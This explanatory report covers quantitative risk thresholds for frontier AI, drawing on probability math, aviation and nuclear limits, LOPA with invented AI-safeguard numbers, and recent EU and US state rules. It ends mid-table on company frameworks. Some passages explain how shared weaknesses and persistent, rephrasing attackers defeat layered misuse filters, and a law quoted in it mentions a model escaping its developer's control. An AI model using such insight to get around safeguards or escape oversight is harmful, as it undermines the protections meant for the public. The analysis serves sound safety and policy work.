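# Setting Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI When No Comparable Disaster Has Happened

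## What a risk threshold is

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be before the people responsible for an activity must make it safer or stop. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants, shipping and rocket launches have used such limits for decades. Governments and companies now want them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable without further protection, according to Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The promise didn't specify what form those thresholds would take, and in August 2025 it was still unclear which ones would be appropriate and how to set them, according to the executive summary of *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*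 (2025).

Risk thresholds for frontier AI are hard to set partly because no AI catastrophe has happened, so there is no record like the crash counts available to an aviation authority. Another difficulty is that people often speak of "a 1% risk" without saying over what period, how much harm or whose models they mean, and no evidence could confirm or refute a figure like that.

### Likelihood and severity

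The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of ..." in *Safety aspects* (2014), their guide for people who write safety standards. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses almost the same words (European Commission, *Article 3*). Severity is the size of the harm, measured in deaths, injuries, money or something else. Likelihood is the probability that the harm occurs. Risk managers use "likelihood" and "probability" as synonyms, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes, although statisticians give "likelihood" a different meaning.

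*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answers form a list of scenarios, each with its probability and damage, and the complete list is the risk. The paper also distinguishes risk from a source of danger. The same ocean, for example, is a much greater risk to someone crossing in a rowboat than to a passenger on a liner. Similarly, a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent is a source of danger, and how much risk it creates depends on who can access it, what its filters block and whether the person asking could carry out the work.

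Their account of probability is useful for events that have never happened, because it treats a probability as a degree of belief based on the available evidence. They reserve the word "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials. To connect the two, they used a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence you would have that a coupon drawn blind will have a number no higher than 632, and you can use the same scale for a horse race or a reactor accident. Someone who uses the scale well is calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about one in ten of the events they give a 10% probability happen. One can check this for weather or elections, but for a catastrophe without precedent one can only check the forecaster on other questions and hope that the skill carries over.

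### Three forms of limit

Engineers often reduce the list to one number, the expected loss. One multiplies each probability by its consequence and adds up the results, which gives a figure in deaths or euros per year, as the textbook chapter TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains. Suppose an activity has three possible accidents:

| Deaths in the accident | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year | Chance per year of at least that many deaths |
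|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 1.0101% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.0101% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.0001% |

The expected loss is 0.3 deaths a year, and each accident contributes a third of it. A regulator who capped expected deaths at one a year would allow the activity and have no reason to worry more about the last row than the first. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading. They wrote that risk is probability *and* consequence, rather than their product, because multiplying the two makes a rare disaster indistinguishable from a common mishap.

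A limit can instead fix one pair of values, such as a chance below 1 in 100,000 a year of an accident with 1,000 or more deaths. The activity in the table exceeds this limit by a factor of ten. Such a limit is easy to state and to test against, but it does not cover an accident with 900 deaths, and it does not distinguish between 1,000 deaths and 100,000.

The fullest form is the F-N curve, a graph with the number of deaths N on the horizontal axis and the frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people on the vertical axis. Both axes usually run in powers of ten. To draw the curve, an analyst sorts the scenarios by severity and adds up their probabilities starting from the worst, as in the last column of the table. The regulator then draws a limit line on the same graph, which generally falls as the death toll rises. The activity passes only if its curve stays below the line at every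 N. Koessler and colleagues found that, at least for deaths, regulators use several pairs of values, as in this graph, much more often than a single pair.

### Rates, periods and probabilities

The table gave its chances per year, and the period is as much a part of the limit as the number of deaths. Take a constant hazard, in the statistician's sense of a rate at which an event tends to occur, and call it λ per year. Cut a span of T years into n short slices. The chance of an event in one slice is about λT/n, so the chance of getting through all of them without an event is (1 − λT/n)^n. As the slices shrink, this approaches e^(−λT). Write H for λT, the hazard that has accumulated over the span, and the probability of at least one event is

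P = 1 − e^(−H).

At a hazard of 1% a year, the probability is just under 1% after one year, 9.5% after ten, 39% after fifty and 63% after a hundred. Inverting the formula gives H = −ln(1 − P), so a 10% chance over a decade corresponds to an H of about 0.105, or 1.05% a year. For small values, P and H are nearly equal, so confusing them causes little error. If the hazard changes from year to year, as it surely does for a technology that developers keep replacing, H is the sum of the yearly hazards and the formula still holds.

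A developer who accepts "a 1% risk" might mean 1% a year, which is nearly 10% over a decade, or 1% over the whole decade, which is about 0.1% a year. The first risk is about ten times the second, and readers can't tell which is meant unless the developer states the period.

### What a complete threshold names

Setting a risk threshold starts with defining the event it covers, and how broad that definition is affects the number. American rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three causes (debris, toxic release and blast). The regulator later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Koessler and colleagues use this case to show that a limit on a narrow category has to be stricter than one on a broad category to keep the total risk the same.

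The developer then chooses a severity cut-off and a period. It could borrow the cut-off from the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a period of twelve months would fit the business cycle, but they note that building a biological weapon may take several years, so a one-year period could miss harm that a model released today helps to cause.

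The unit is what the limit applies to, such as a model, a company or society as a whole, and people leave it out more often than any other part of a threshold. If fifty models are on the market and each just meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, society faces a chance of about 1 in 200 a year, assuming the risks are independent. Regulators who set a limit per company would have to specify how many models share it, and someone would have to divide a limit for society among companies.

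Whoever sets a threshold must also decide whether it covers total or marginal risk. Total risk is the baseline risk that would exist without the AI system plus the marginal risk that the system adds. Criminals attacked hospitals' computers before language models existed, so a limit on total risk would hold a developer responsible for attacks it had nothing to do with. Koessler and colleagues therefore prefer limits on marginal risk wherever AI worsens an existing danger. They also prefer to measure the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would kill far more people than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

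The weak point of a marginal limit is the choice of baseline. Developers can measure added risk against a fixed date or against the tools already available, including their rivals' models. A fixed date may constrain a careful company while its rivals go ahead. A moving baseline permits what the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry association, calls "risk creep". If twenty releases each add 0.05 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, every one passes a marginal limit of 0.1 points, but together they add a full percentage point.

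Finally, a threshold needs a rule about place and cause. US nuclear regulators count individual risk within one mile of a plant and societal risk within fifty, but an AI company with customers everywhere can hardly set such a boundary. Courts ask whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's act, and one could ask the same of a model, perhaps leaving out indirect effects such as job losses. A threshold with all these parts might read, with numbers chosen only for illustration: "The chance that someone uses any of this company's models to cause an event that kills more than 1,000 people, anywhere in the world, and that would not have happened without those models must stay below 1 in 10,000 in any calendar year."

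### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

A risk threshold, in the sense used here, directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Most thresholds now in use for AI do not. A compute threshold is an amount of computation spent on training a model. The AI Act places general-purpose models above 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) in a class with stricter duties. A capability threshold is an ability that triggers extra safeguards, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. These terms are not used consistently, and OpenAI's 2023 framework called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds".

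Computation is easy to measure early but only loosely related to harm, so Koessler and colleagues would use it as a first filter for deciding which models to examine further. Capability is a better proxy, but harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. A company that sets capability thresholds without estimating risk may unknowingly tolerate far more danger in one field than in another.

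Risk thresholds let a company measure the risks of cyberattacks and pandemics in the same units. They also stop it from deciding what is acceptable after it has seen the result. The objection is that the estimates are unreliable, and that a company facing a strict limit has an incentive to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues conclude that developers should use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. That seems sensible for day-to-day decisions, because a company can test a model's capabilities more reliably than it can estimate the chance of disaster. But a company still needs such an estimate to claim that a capability threshold keeps the risk below 1 in 10,000.

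### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks designers of large aircraft to ensure that catastrophic failures are "extremely improbable" (*AC 25.1309-1A*, 1988). Koessler and colleagues give the corresponding number as one in a billion per flight-hour, for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces a figure of that size to an overall objective of less than one accident per 10 million flight-hours from all of an aircraft's systems. If about 100 different failure conditions could each cause a fatal accident, dividing that allowance equally gives one in a billion per flight-hour as the limit for each condition, rather than for the whole aircraft.

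Koessler and colleagues cite two limits from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. A nuclear plant's risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding protection until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. At 1 in 50,000, for example, the plant may run, but its owner cannot reject a cheap improvement just because the risk is already below the upper limit. The principle dates back to Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Critics say the principle is vague, encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation.

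Comparing the two industries requires converting risk per flight hour into risk per person per year. Someone who flies 100 hours a year on aircraft that just meet the objective of one accident per 10 million hours has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of being in such an accident. If every accident killed everyone aboard, that risk would fall in the middle of the British ALARP band.

There is less agreement on large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a review in which the acceptable likelihood of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. This range is so wide that someone looking for an existing limit to copy for AI could find one to suit almost any preference.

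At the 2025 AI Action Summit, experts from both industries joined AI developers and officials to discuss the comparison. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the meeting, lists the difficulties: the systems are new and keep changing, they have countless uses, and there is little data on past incidents. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. Their reply suggests that a limit need not wait for a disaster. But nuclear engineers could often draw on failure rates for individual components, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, and no such record exists for the ways people might misuse a new model.

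### Chance, ignorance and the missing precedent

A probability can reflect chance variation, lack of knowledge about the hazard, or both. Chance variation remains even when the hazard is perfectly known, because nobody can say in which year the event will come. Suppose one system has a known hazard of 1% a year. For another system, analysts are 90% confident that the hazard is 0.1% a year and 10% confident that it is 9.1%. The average is 1% in both cases, so a threshold based only on the average would treat them alike. Yet research could show which hazard the second system has, while it could not improve on the 1% for the first. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick held that a full statement of risk needs a family of risk curves, with a degree of confidence attached to each, rather than a single curve.

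More knowledge could reduce most of the uncertainty about frontier AI, and "no precedent" covers three separate gaps. First, no catastrophe of the relevant kind has occurred. This is only slightly reassuring, because with a hazard of 10% a year, there would still be a 74% chance of three years without an event. Second, the technology is changing, so the absence of catastrophes with older models may be weak evidence about a stronger model, or about the same model with new tools. Third, there is no agreed class of similar cases from which to estimate a rate. An analyst estimating the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack could start from past terrorist attacks, laboratory accidents or the misuse of earlier technologies, and would get a different starting figure each time. Kaplan and Garrick did not think that missing data excused anyone from giving a number, and wrote that without enough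 data "there is nothing else one can do but use probability".

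## How likelihood and severity determine the safeguards

Refineries and fuel depots use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to work out how good their safeguards must be to meet a risk threshold. The analyst estimates how often a dangerous situation arises, such as an overfilled tank, multiplies that by the chance that each safeguard fails to stop it, and compares the result with the threshold. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an engineering body, developed LOPA in the 1990s with Dow and several other companies, according to *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020). An AI company could do the same calculation for attempts to misuse a model, although some of the numbers would be much harder to obtain.

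The international standard IEC 61508 covers safety systems with electrical and electronic parts in any industry, and a second international standard, IEC 61511, adapts it for process plants. The European edition of the guidance, *EN 61511-3* (2017), describes LOPA in an "informative" annex, so a plant may choose another method.

British fuel depots adopted LOPA after an accident at Buncefield, north of London, in December 2005. A petrol tank there had a gauge that staff used to monitor filling and a separate switch that was meant to stop the filling automatically. The gauge stuck and the switch failed, according to Open University course material. Petrol overflowed, the vapour exploded and the fire burned for five days.

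### From severity to a required failure rate

A LOPA begins with one scenario, such as an overflow that leads to an explosion, and an estimate of how many people it would kill. That number determines how often the company may let the scenario happen. The Process Safety Leadership Group, a panel of specialists from industry and the regulator, set such limits for depots in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). The last column below, added here, gives the number of safeguards a depot would need if the danger arose once a year and each safeguard failed one time in ten, independently of the others.

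| Deaths in the scenario | "Broadly acceptable" below this chance per year | Safeguards needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 |
| 2–10 | 1 in 1 million | 6 |
| 11–50 | 1 in 10 million | 7 |

The ALARP principle applies between these figures and 1 in 10,000, as it does to nuclear plants. Severity affects the calculation only through the choice of limit, and an analyst who misjudges severity by one row of the table gets the number of safeguards wrong by one. The table stops at fifty deaths. Under a separate British limit, an accident that kills fifty or more people is intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year, but that limit covers everything a company does at a site. Depots sometimes compared a single scenario with a limit meant for all hazards together, which left no allowance for the other scenarios.

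The analyst then estimates how often events that could start the accident occur. LOPA calls these initiating events, and each one places a demand on the safeguards. For equipment, the frequency is the failure rate. For human error, it is the number of times someone does a task multiplied by the chance of getting it wrong. In Chambers's example, a worker connects a delivery to the wrong tank one time in 200, and the depot fills tanks 50 times a year, so this mistake happens 0.25 times a year.

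A safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it fails when it is needed. If the safeguards fail independently of one another, then

harm frequency = attempt frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ.

An attempt at AI misuse corresponds to the initiating event at a depot. Dividing the tolerable frequency of harm by the frequency of attempts gives the highest combined probability of failure on demand (PFD) that the safeguards may have.

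Chambers works through a fictitious depot with figures typical of real studies. Five things can start an overflow: a stuck gauge, the wrong tank, a miscalculation of the free space, a ship that delivers too much, and a valve that stays open. Three safeguards (an alarm, a check by a second operator and an automatic trip) each fail one time in ten. The calculation also includes a 3% chance of calm weather and an 80% chance of delayed ignition, which are not safeguards. For the wrong tank, which has a frequency of 0.25 per year, the result is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 6 in a million per year.

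Together, the five routes give an accident frequency of about 22 in a million per year. Chambers uses a target of 1 in 10 million per year because the explosion could reach the public. The accident is therefore about 220 times too frequent, and the depot needs another safeguard with a PFD of no more than 0.00456. An analyst who looked only at the worst route would have accepted a PFD of 0.0167, nearly four times too high. Chambers, who reviewed such studies for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), saw many that considered only one initiating event. An AI developer could make the same error by checking each type of misuse separately against the full limit without adding up the risks.

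### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), according to how rarely they fail dangerously. The certification company Intertek (2026) reproduces the ranges:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand, for functions needed rarely | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
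| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The extra safeguard at Chambers's depot would have to reach SIL 2. To claim that level, the standard requires a supplier to show quality control, verification and failure analysis as well as a favourable calculation.

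*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* allows automatic protection that does not comply with IEC 61511 to be credited with a probability of failure on demand no lower than 0.1. Analysts also may not assume that a plant's ordinary control system has fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, even if the plant's own records suggest a lower rate. One reason is that staff may alter an ordinary control system without the strict checks that apply to a safety system, so its record may not hold after the next change. AI developers often change their models and filters too. By the same reasoning, a developer that cannot show how it controls those changes should not credit any one safeguard with stopping more than nine attempts in ten, even if the safeguard did better in recent tests.

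The standard draws the line between the table's two columns at one demand a year. An emergency switch that sits idle for years can break without anyone noticing, so the engineer estimates the chance that it will fail when needed. An AI filter runs all the time, but it can misjudge a dangerous request and let it through while otherwise working normally. The chance of failure per attempt is therefore a more useful measure for AI than breakdowns per hour, even when attempts come more than once a year.

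### A hypothetical AI developer

Suppose a company expects ten serious attempts a year to misuse its model (all numbers here are invented). It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters inputs and outputs, and monitors accounts. Each of these three safeguard layers fails one time in ten, and every attempt that gets past all three causes harm. The harm frequency is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year, or one harm per century on average. If the target is 0.001 a year, that is ten times too high. To meet the target, the company could add a fourth layer as good as the others, or improve one of the three until it fails only one time in a hundred.

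The answer depends heavily on the number of attempts:

| Serious attempts per year | Harms per year with three layers | Layers needed for 0.001 harms per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 6 |

A tenfold error in the attempt frequency therefore changes the number of layers needed by one. In general, if each layer has the same PFD, q, the number needed is log(attempts ÷ target) ÷ log(1 ÷ q), rounded up. For ten attempts a year, the company would need four layers if each failed one time in ten, but eight if each failed three times in ten.

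The company must also decide what counts as one attempt. Unlike an overfilled tank, a person can rephrase a failed request and try again. If all the layers together fail once in 1,000 requests, and each request is independent, someone who makes 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The company therefore cannot use a failure rate per request in a formula that counts attackers. It could instead count everything one person or group does towards the same goal as a single attempt, and test whether its safeguards withstand the whole effort.

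The assumption that every successful attempt causes harm is pessimistic, since someone who obtains dangerous instructions may still lack the skill or materials to use them. If only one in ten could follow through, the example would give 0.001 harms a year and meet the target with three layers. This fraction has the same role in the calculation as calm weather in the depot example, and here it lowers the estimate as much as a whole safeguard would. The company can't control it or easily check it, and a more capable model may raise it by helping people overcome the practical difficulties. Chambers warns that such factors can sway the whole result and that analysts should avoid being too cautious or too optimistic about them.

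### When the layers fail together

The multiplication is valid only if one layer's failure makes the next layer's failure no more likely. Suppose instead that some shared weakness defeats all three layers in 2% of attempts, and that in the other 98% the layers fail independently, one time in ten each. The chance that all three fail is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098,

or about 2.1%, where independence gave 0.1%. With ten attempts a year, the harm frequency rises from 0.01 to 0.21. The company would expect a harm about every five years, and it would miss its target by a factor of 210.

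Engineers call this common-cause failure, and adding layers that share the weakness does little to reduce it. A fourth such layer would lower the 2.1% failure rate only to about 2.01%, while one that lacked the weakness and failed one time in ten would lower it to 0.21%. If every layer shared the weakness, meeting a target of 0.001 harms a year with ten attempts a year would require the company to ensure that the weakness let through no more than 1 attempt in 10,000, however many layers it had.

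Whether safeguards meet even a lenient limit can depend on whether their layers fail independently. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an illustrative limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. With ten attempts a year, two independent layers that each fail one time in ten would allow an average of 0.1 harms a year, or a 9.5% chance of at least one, which just meets the limit. If a shared weakness also defeated both layers in 2% of attempts, the chance would rise to about 26%.

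A company that tests its layers one at a time may not notice that they share a weakness. Suppose two systems each have three layers, and every layer fails in 10% of attempts. In the first system the failures are independent, so all three layers fail together in 0.1% of attempts. In the second, 2 of those 10 percentage points come from a shared weakness, and all three fail together in about 2.05%. Testing each layer separately would give the same results for both systems, although all three layers fail about twenty times as often in the second. Testers can detect the difference by following the same attempts through every layer. In the second system, 27% of the attempts that beat the first layer also beat the second, and 77% of those beat the third. With independent layers, both figures would be 10%.

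Safeguards at a fuel depot can look separate but depend on the same part. Chambers and Pearson (2011) point out in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* that two alarms may both rely on one valve to stop the flow, and if it jams, neither alarm can prevent the overflow. Two alarms may also rely on one operator. In Chambers's depot, the high-level alarm gets no credit when a stuck gauge starts the accident, because the alarm takes its reading from that gauge. Separate instruments can still share a maintenance team, and in its account of Buncefield, HSE blames poor design and maintenance of the protection systems.

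With AI, the shared element can be the attacker. Suppose 98 out of 100 attackers are amateurs who beat each layer one time in ten, and the other two are experts who beat every layer. The average chance of beating all the layers is the same 2.1%, even if the layers share no parts. Attackers can also pass on what they learn, so the share of attempts that defeat every layer may jump within days, a risk that doesn't apply to a depot's valves.

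A flaw in a model can also defeat two safeguards at once. If a company builds its filter from the same model as the assistant it protects, or trains both on the same examples, a request that gets past one may well get past the other. Checks on who may open an account rely on different evidence, so they are less likely to share the flaw, although an expert with a convincing false identity could still get past both the checks and the filter. Independence is a matter of degree, and a developer has to estimate it for each pair of safeguards.

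IEC 61511 requires plants to assess, by calculation or judgement, whether shared causes of failure are rare enough. Its companion IEC (2010), part 6 of IEC 61508, contains a method for the calculation. A common approach uses a "beta factor", the fraction of a layer's failures that it shares with the others, which would be 0.2 for the system with the shared weakness above. But the method in IEC 61508 is for hardware, and an AI developer can't get a figure for two models trained on similar data from experience with sensors and valves. Slides from Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) call LOPA "not well suited to complex systems" because layers that depend on each other break its central assumption. The same problem seems to apply to AI safeguards. LOPA can still show a developer how much the result depends on the layers being independent, but that result is only as reliable as the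 evidence for their independence.

### What earns credit as a layer

Each layer in the formula divides the estimated risk by ten or more, so companies have an incentive to count too many. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* therefore counts a safeguard only if it is effective, auditable, and independent of the other safeguards and of the initiating event. To be effective, it must detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. An alarm with nobody to answer it fails this test, and occasional checks by staff do not count.

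The same rules would disqualify some AI safeguards, or at least merge them with others. Software that flags suspicious accounts is only part of a layer, which also needs a person or an automatic process to suspend those accounts. A weekly review can catch a user who needs months of help, but it comes too late to stop one who needs a single answer. A review team that looks only at conversations the filter has flagged cannot catch what the filter misses, so the developer should treat the team and the filter as one layer.

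The audit requirement means that safeguards must be tested again after they are first approved. Depot operators have to ask how a safeguard could deteriorate, what someone should check and how often. An AI developer would need to ask the same questions after each change to the model or its filters, and whenever attackers found a new approach.

### Which inputs AI developers can measure

Campos and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI have proposed an AI counterpart to this calculation. A developer starts from a limit on risk and picks a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. It then works out how well its safeguards must perform once the model reaches that score. Any two of these quantities determine the third. Campos and colleagues observe that few safeguards exist against the worst AI risks, so a developer often has to take their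 performance as given and limit the model's capabilities instead. In LOPA terms, such a developer has no fourth layer to add, and must reduce either the number of dangerous attempts or the harm a successful one could do.

According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), published estimates of AI risk mostly cover only capabilities, and work that assigns probabilities to events tends to overlook how one event changes the chance of another. A developer would repeat that mistake if it reported a separate failure rate for each safeguard and multiplied the rates together.

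| Input | Where a fuel depot gets it | What an AI developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable harm frequency | Official guidance, by number of deaths | Adopt or choose one, since no test can supply it |
| Attempt frequency | Equipment records and counts of tasks | Count the attempts it detects and estimate the rest |
| Each layer's PFD | Site records, component data and regular tests | Measure it against test attackers |
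| Chance that all layers fail together | Analysis of shared parts and people | Run the same attacks through every layer |
| Chance that a successful attempt causes harm | Weather records and surveys of ignition sources | Estimate it, with help from specialists |

The frequency of attempts is especially hard to estimate. A developer can search its own logs, but the attempts it most needs to count look like ordinary use. An attacker may also spread one effort over several accounts or companies. Even fuel depot operators, who know their own equipment, have missed initiating events and so may have underestimated how often their safeguards would be needed.

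Past counts also reflect the safeguards in place at the time, as Chambers and Pearson point out for records of human error. If strict account checks have already discouraged some attackers, the developer's logs will show fewer attempts than they would without the checks. If the developer uses that lower count and then credits the checks as a separate layer of protection, it counts their benefit twice. It also cannot assume that the count would stay the same if it removed the checks.

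A developer can measure the layers' failure rates more directly, since it can hire people to attack its own system, though these tests cover only the methods the testers try and the effort they put in. Depots faced a milder form of this problem when they relied on manufacturers' figures for tank gauges. Chambers and Pearson found studies that used a radar sensor's failure rate as the rate for the whole gauging system, and the sensor itself worked well only if someone had set it up correctly. The corresponding error for an AI safeguard would be to test a filter alone on a fixed list of requests and then claim the same failure rate for the product that customers use.

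The same review shows that a calculation can look exact but rest on weak numbers. Some depots claimed that operators would make a mistake only once in 1,000 tasks, a rate that HSE's experts considered very low and in need of strong evidence. An engineer at one company could justify its figures only by saying that the company had always used them. Other depots took the chance of ignition from data on blowouts at offshore platforms. Agreement between sources did not prove that a figure was right, because figures in one database are often copied from another. An AI developer that used a rate from an older model, or from another company's safeguards, would need to show that the two cases were alike.

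## What laws and company frameworks specify

The EU and American rules for frontier AI set no tolerable accident frequency, although official guidance gives one for fuel depots. California, New York and Illinois define how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but set no maximum probability for it. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice must estimate likelihood, but they may do so with a word such as "unlikely". Most companies have written capability thresholds instead of limits on probability.

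Koessler and colleagues quote a clause from the commitments companies made in Seoul that let them define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. A company could therefore keep its commitments without estimating a probability.

### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. Developers can comply by following the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Independent experts chosen by the European Commission led the drafting of its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces.

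Measure 3.4 of the Code requires a developer to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk but lets it choose the format. The developer can give a score such as "moderate", a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high", or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. Readers can check whether a risk is below a numerical limit only if the developer gives percentages. If one developer called a 20% yearly chance "unlikely" and another used the same word for 0.01%, their reports would look alike even though one probability would be 2,000 times the other.

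Measure 4.1 covers how a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The developer must divide each risk into measurable tiers defined by what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It may also include estimates of risk or of the model's propensities (how the model tends to behave) in the definitions. It can use another criterion instead of tiers only if tiers do not suit the risk and the risk is not on the Code's list of specified risks. A developer can therefore satisfy the Code for a specified risk with capability thresholds alone, but not with risk thresholds alone.

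The developer must still explain how its tiers keep each risk, and the model's overall risk, at an acceptable level. This seems to require deciding what level is acceptable, and the Code leaves that decision to the developer.

The developer must also include a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the assessment is wrong (for instance, because testers failed to draw out everything the model could do), or attackers find a way around the safeguards. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, but a developer could calculate one. Suppose it believes that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can score 60% on a test of laboratory skills. If new tools typically add 10 points in the year after release, and outside testers typically get 5 points more from a model than the developer's staff do, the developer should add the safeguards when the model scores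 45% in its own tests. These numbers are invented, but a developer could obtain real ones by checking its old assessments against later results. The Code lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the things a margin should reflect.

If the risk is not acceptable, Measure 4.2 bars the developer from going ahead. The developer must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Measure 7.2 requires the developer to give the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, a report with a detailed justification for proceeding and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Officials can later check whether any of those conditions has arisen.

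The Code applies these steps to one model at a time. Its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules on systemic risk, and each may sell several models. Every model could pass its own assessment while their combined risk exceeded what any regulator would accept.

### Three American state laws

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two results:

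- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or
- more than $1 billion of damage to, or loss of, property.

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

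The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, contains the same cut-offs. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). The engrossed text of that bill, the version one chamber passed to the other, also sets the cut-offs at 50 people and $1 billion (Illinois General Assembly, *SB0315*).

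Legislators appear to have treated the casualty threshold as negotiable. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version of SB 53 with a cut-off of 100 people. Even that is far below the 1,000 deaths that make an event catastrophic in Britain's National Risk Register. Because the casualty test applies only to single incidents, forty unconnected attacks that each killed 40 people would not meet it, despite causing 1,600 deaths in total. An incident with 51 serious injuries falls into the same category as a pandemic that kills millions.

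None of these definitions includes a probability or a time period. "Foreseeable and material" presumably excludes far-fetched risks, but a developer that estimated a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year could not tell from the definition whether its risk was material. An earlier New York bill addressed likelihood by requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If "probable" means more likely than not, that test would have excluded almost every risk that a threshold of 1% or 1 in 10,000 is meant to control. New York later adopted California's definition, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes.

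The laws of California and New York define the baseline more precisely. They exclude risks from information that the public can already get in much the same form, unless the source is another foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that the information its model provides adds no risk. For information, at least, this rule prevents "risk creep" from one release to the next.

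Both states let developers set their own thresholds. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and then follow it. New York requires a detailed description. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, including a failure to follow the framework, and up to $3 million for later ones. These penalties may discourage precision, because it is easier to show that a company has broken a precise threshold than a promise to act "as appropriate".

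Illinois will also require an independent audit, starting in 2028 at the earliest. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor can check whether a developer followed its framework, but unless the framework limits the likelihood of harm, the auditor has no agreed number for judging the remaining risk.

### What the companies wrote

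*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. The table shows its findings for the 2025 versions of five of them.

| Company | Severity of harm | Likelihood of harm | Commitment to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Catastrophic harm, without a number | Attackers "highly unlikely" to get consistent, dangerous help | Pause training of more capable models |
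| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No accepted probability | Halt development at its "Critical" tier |
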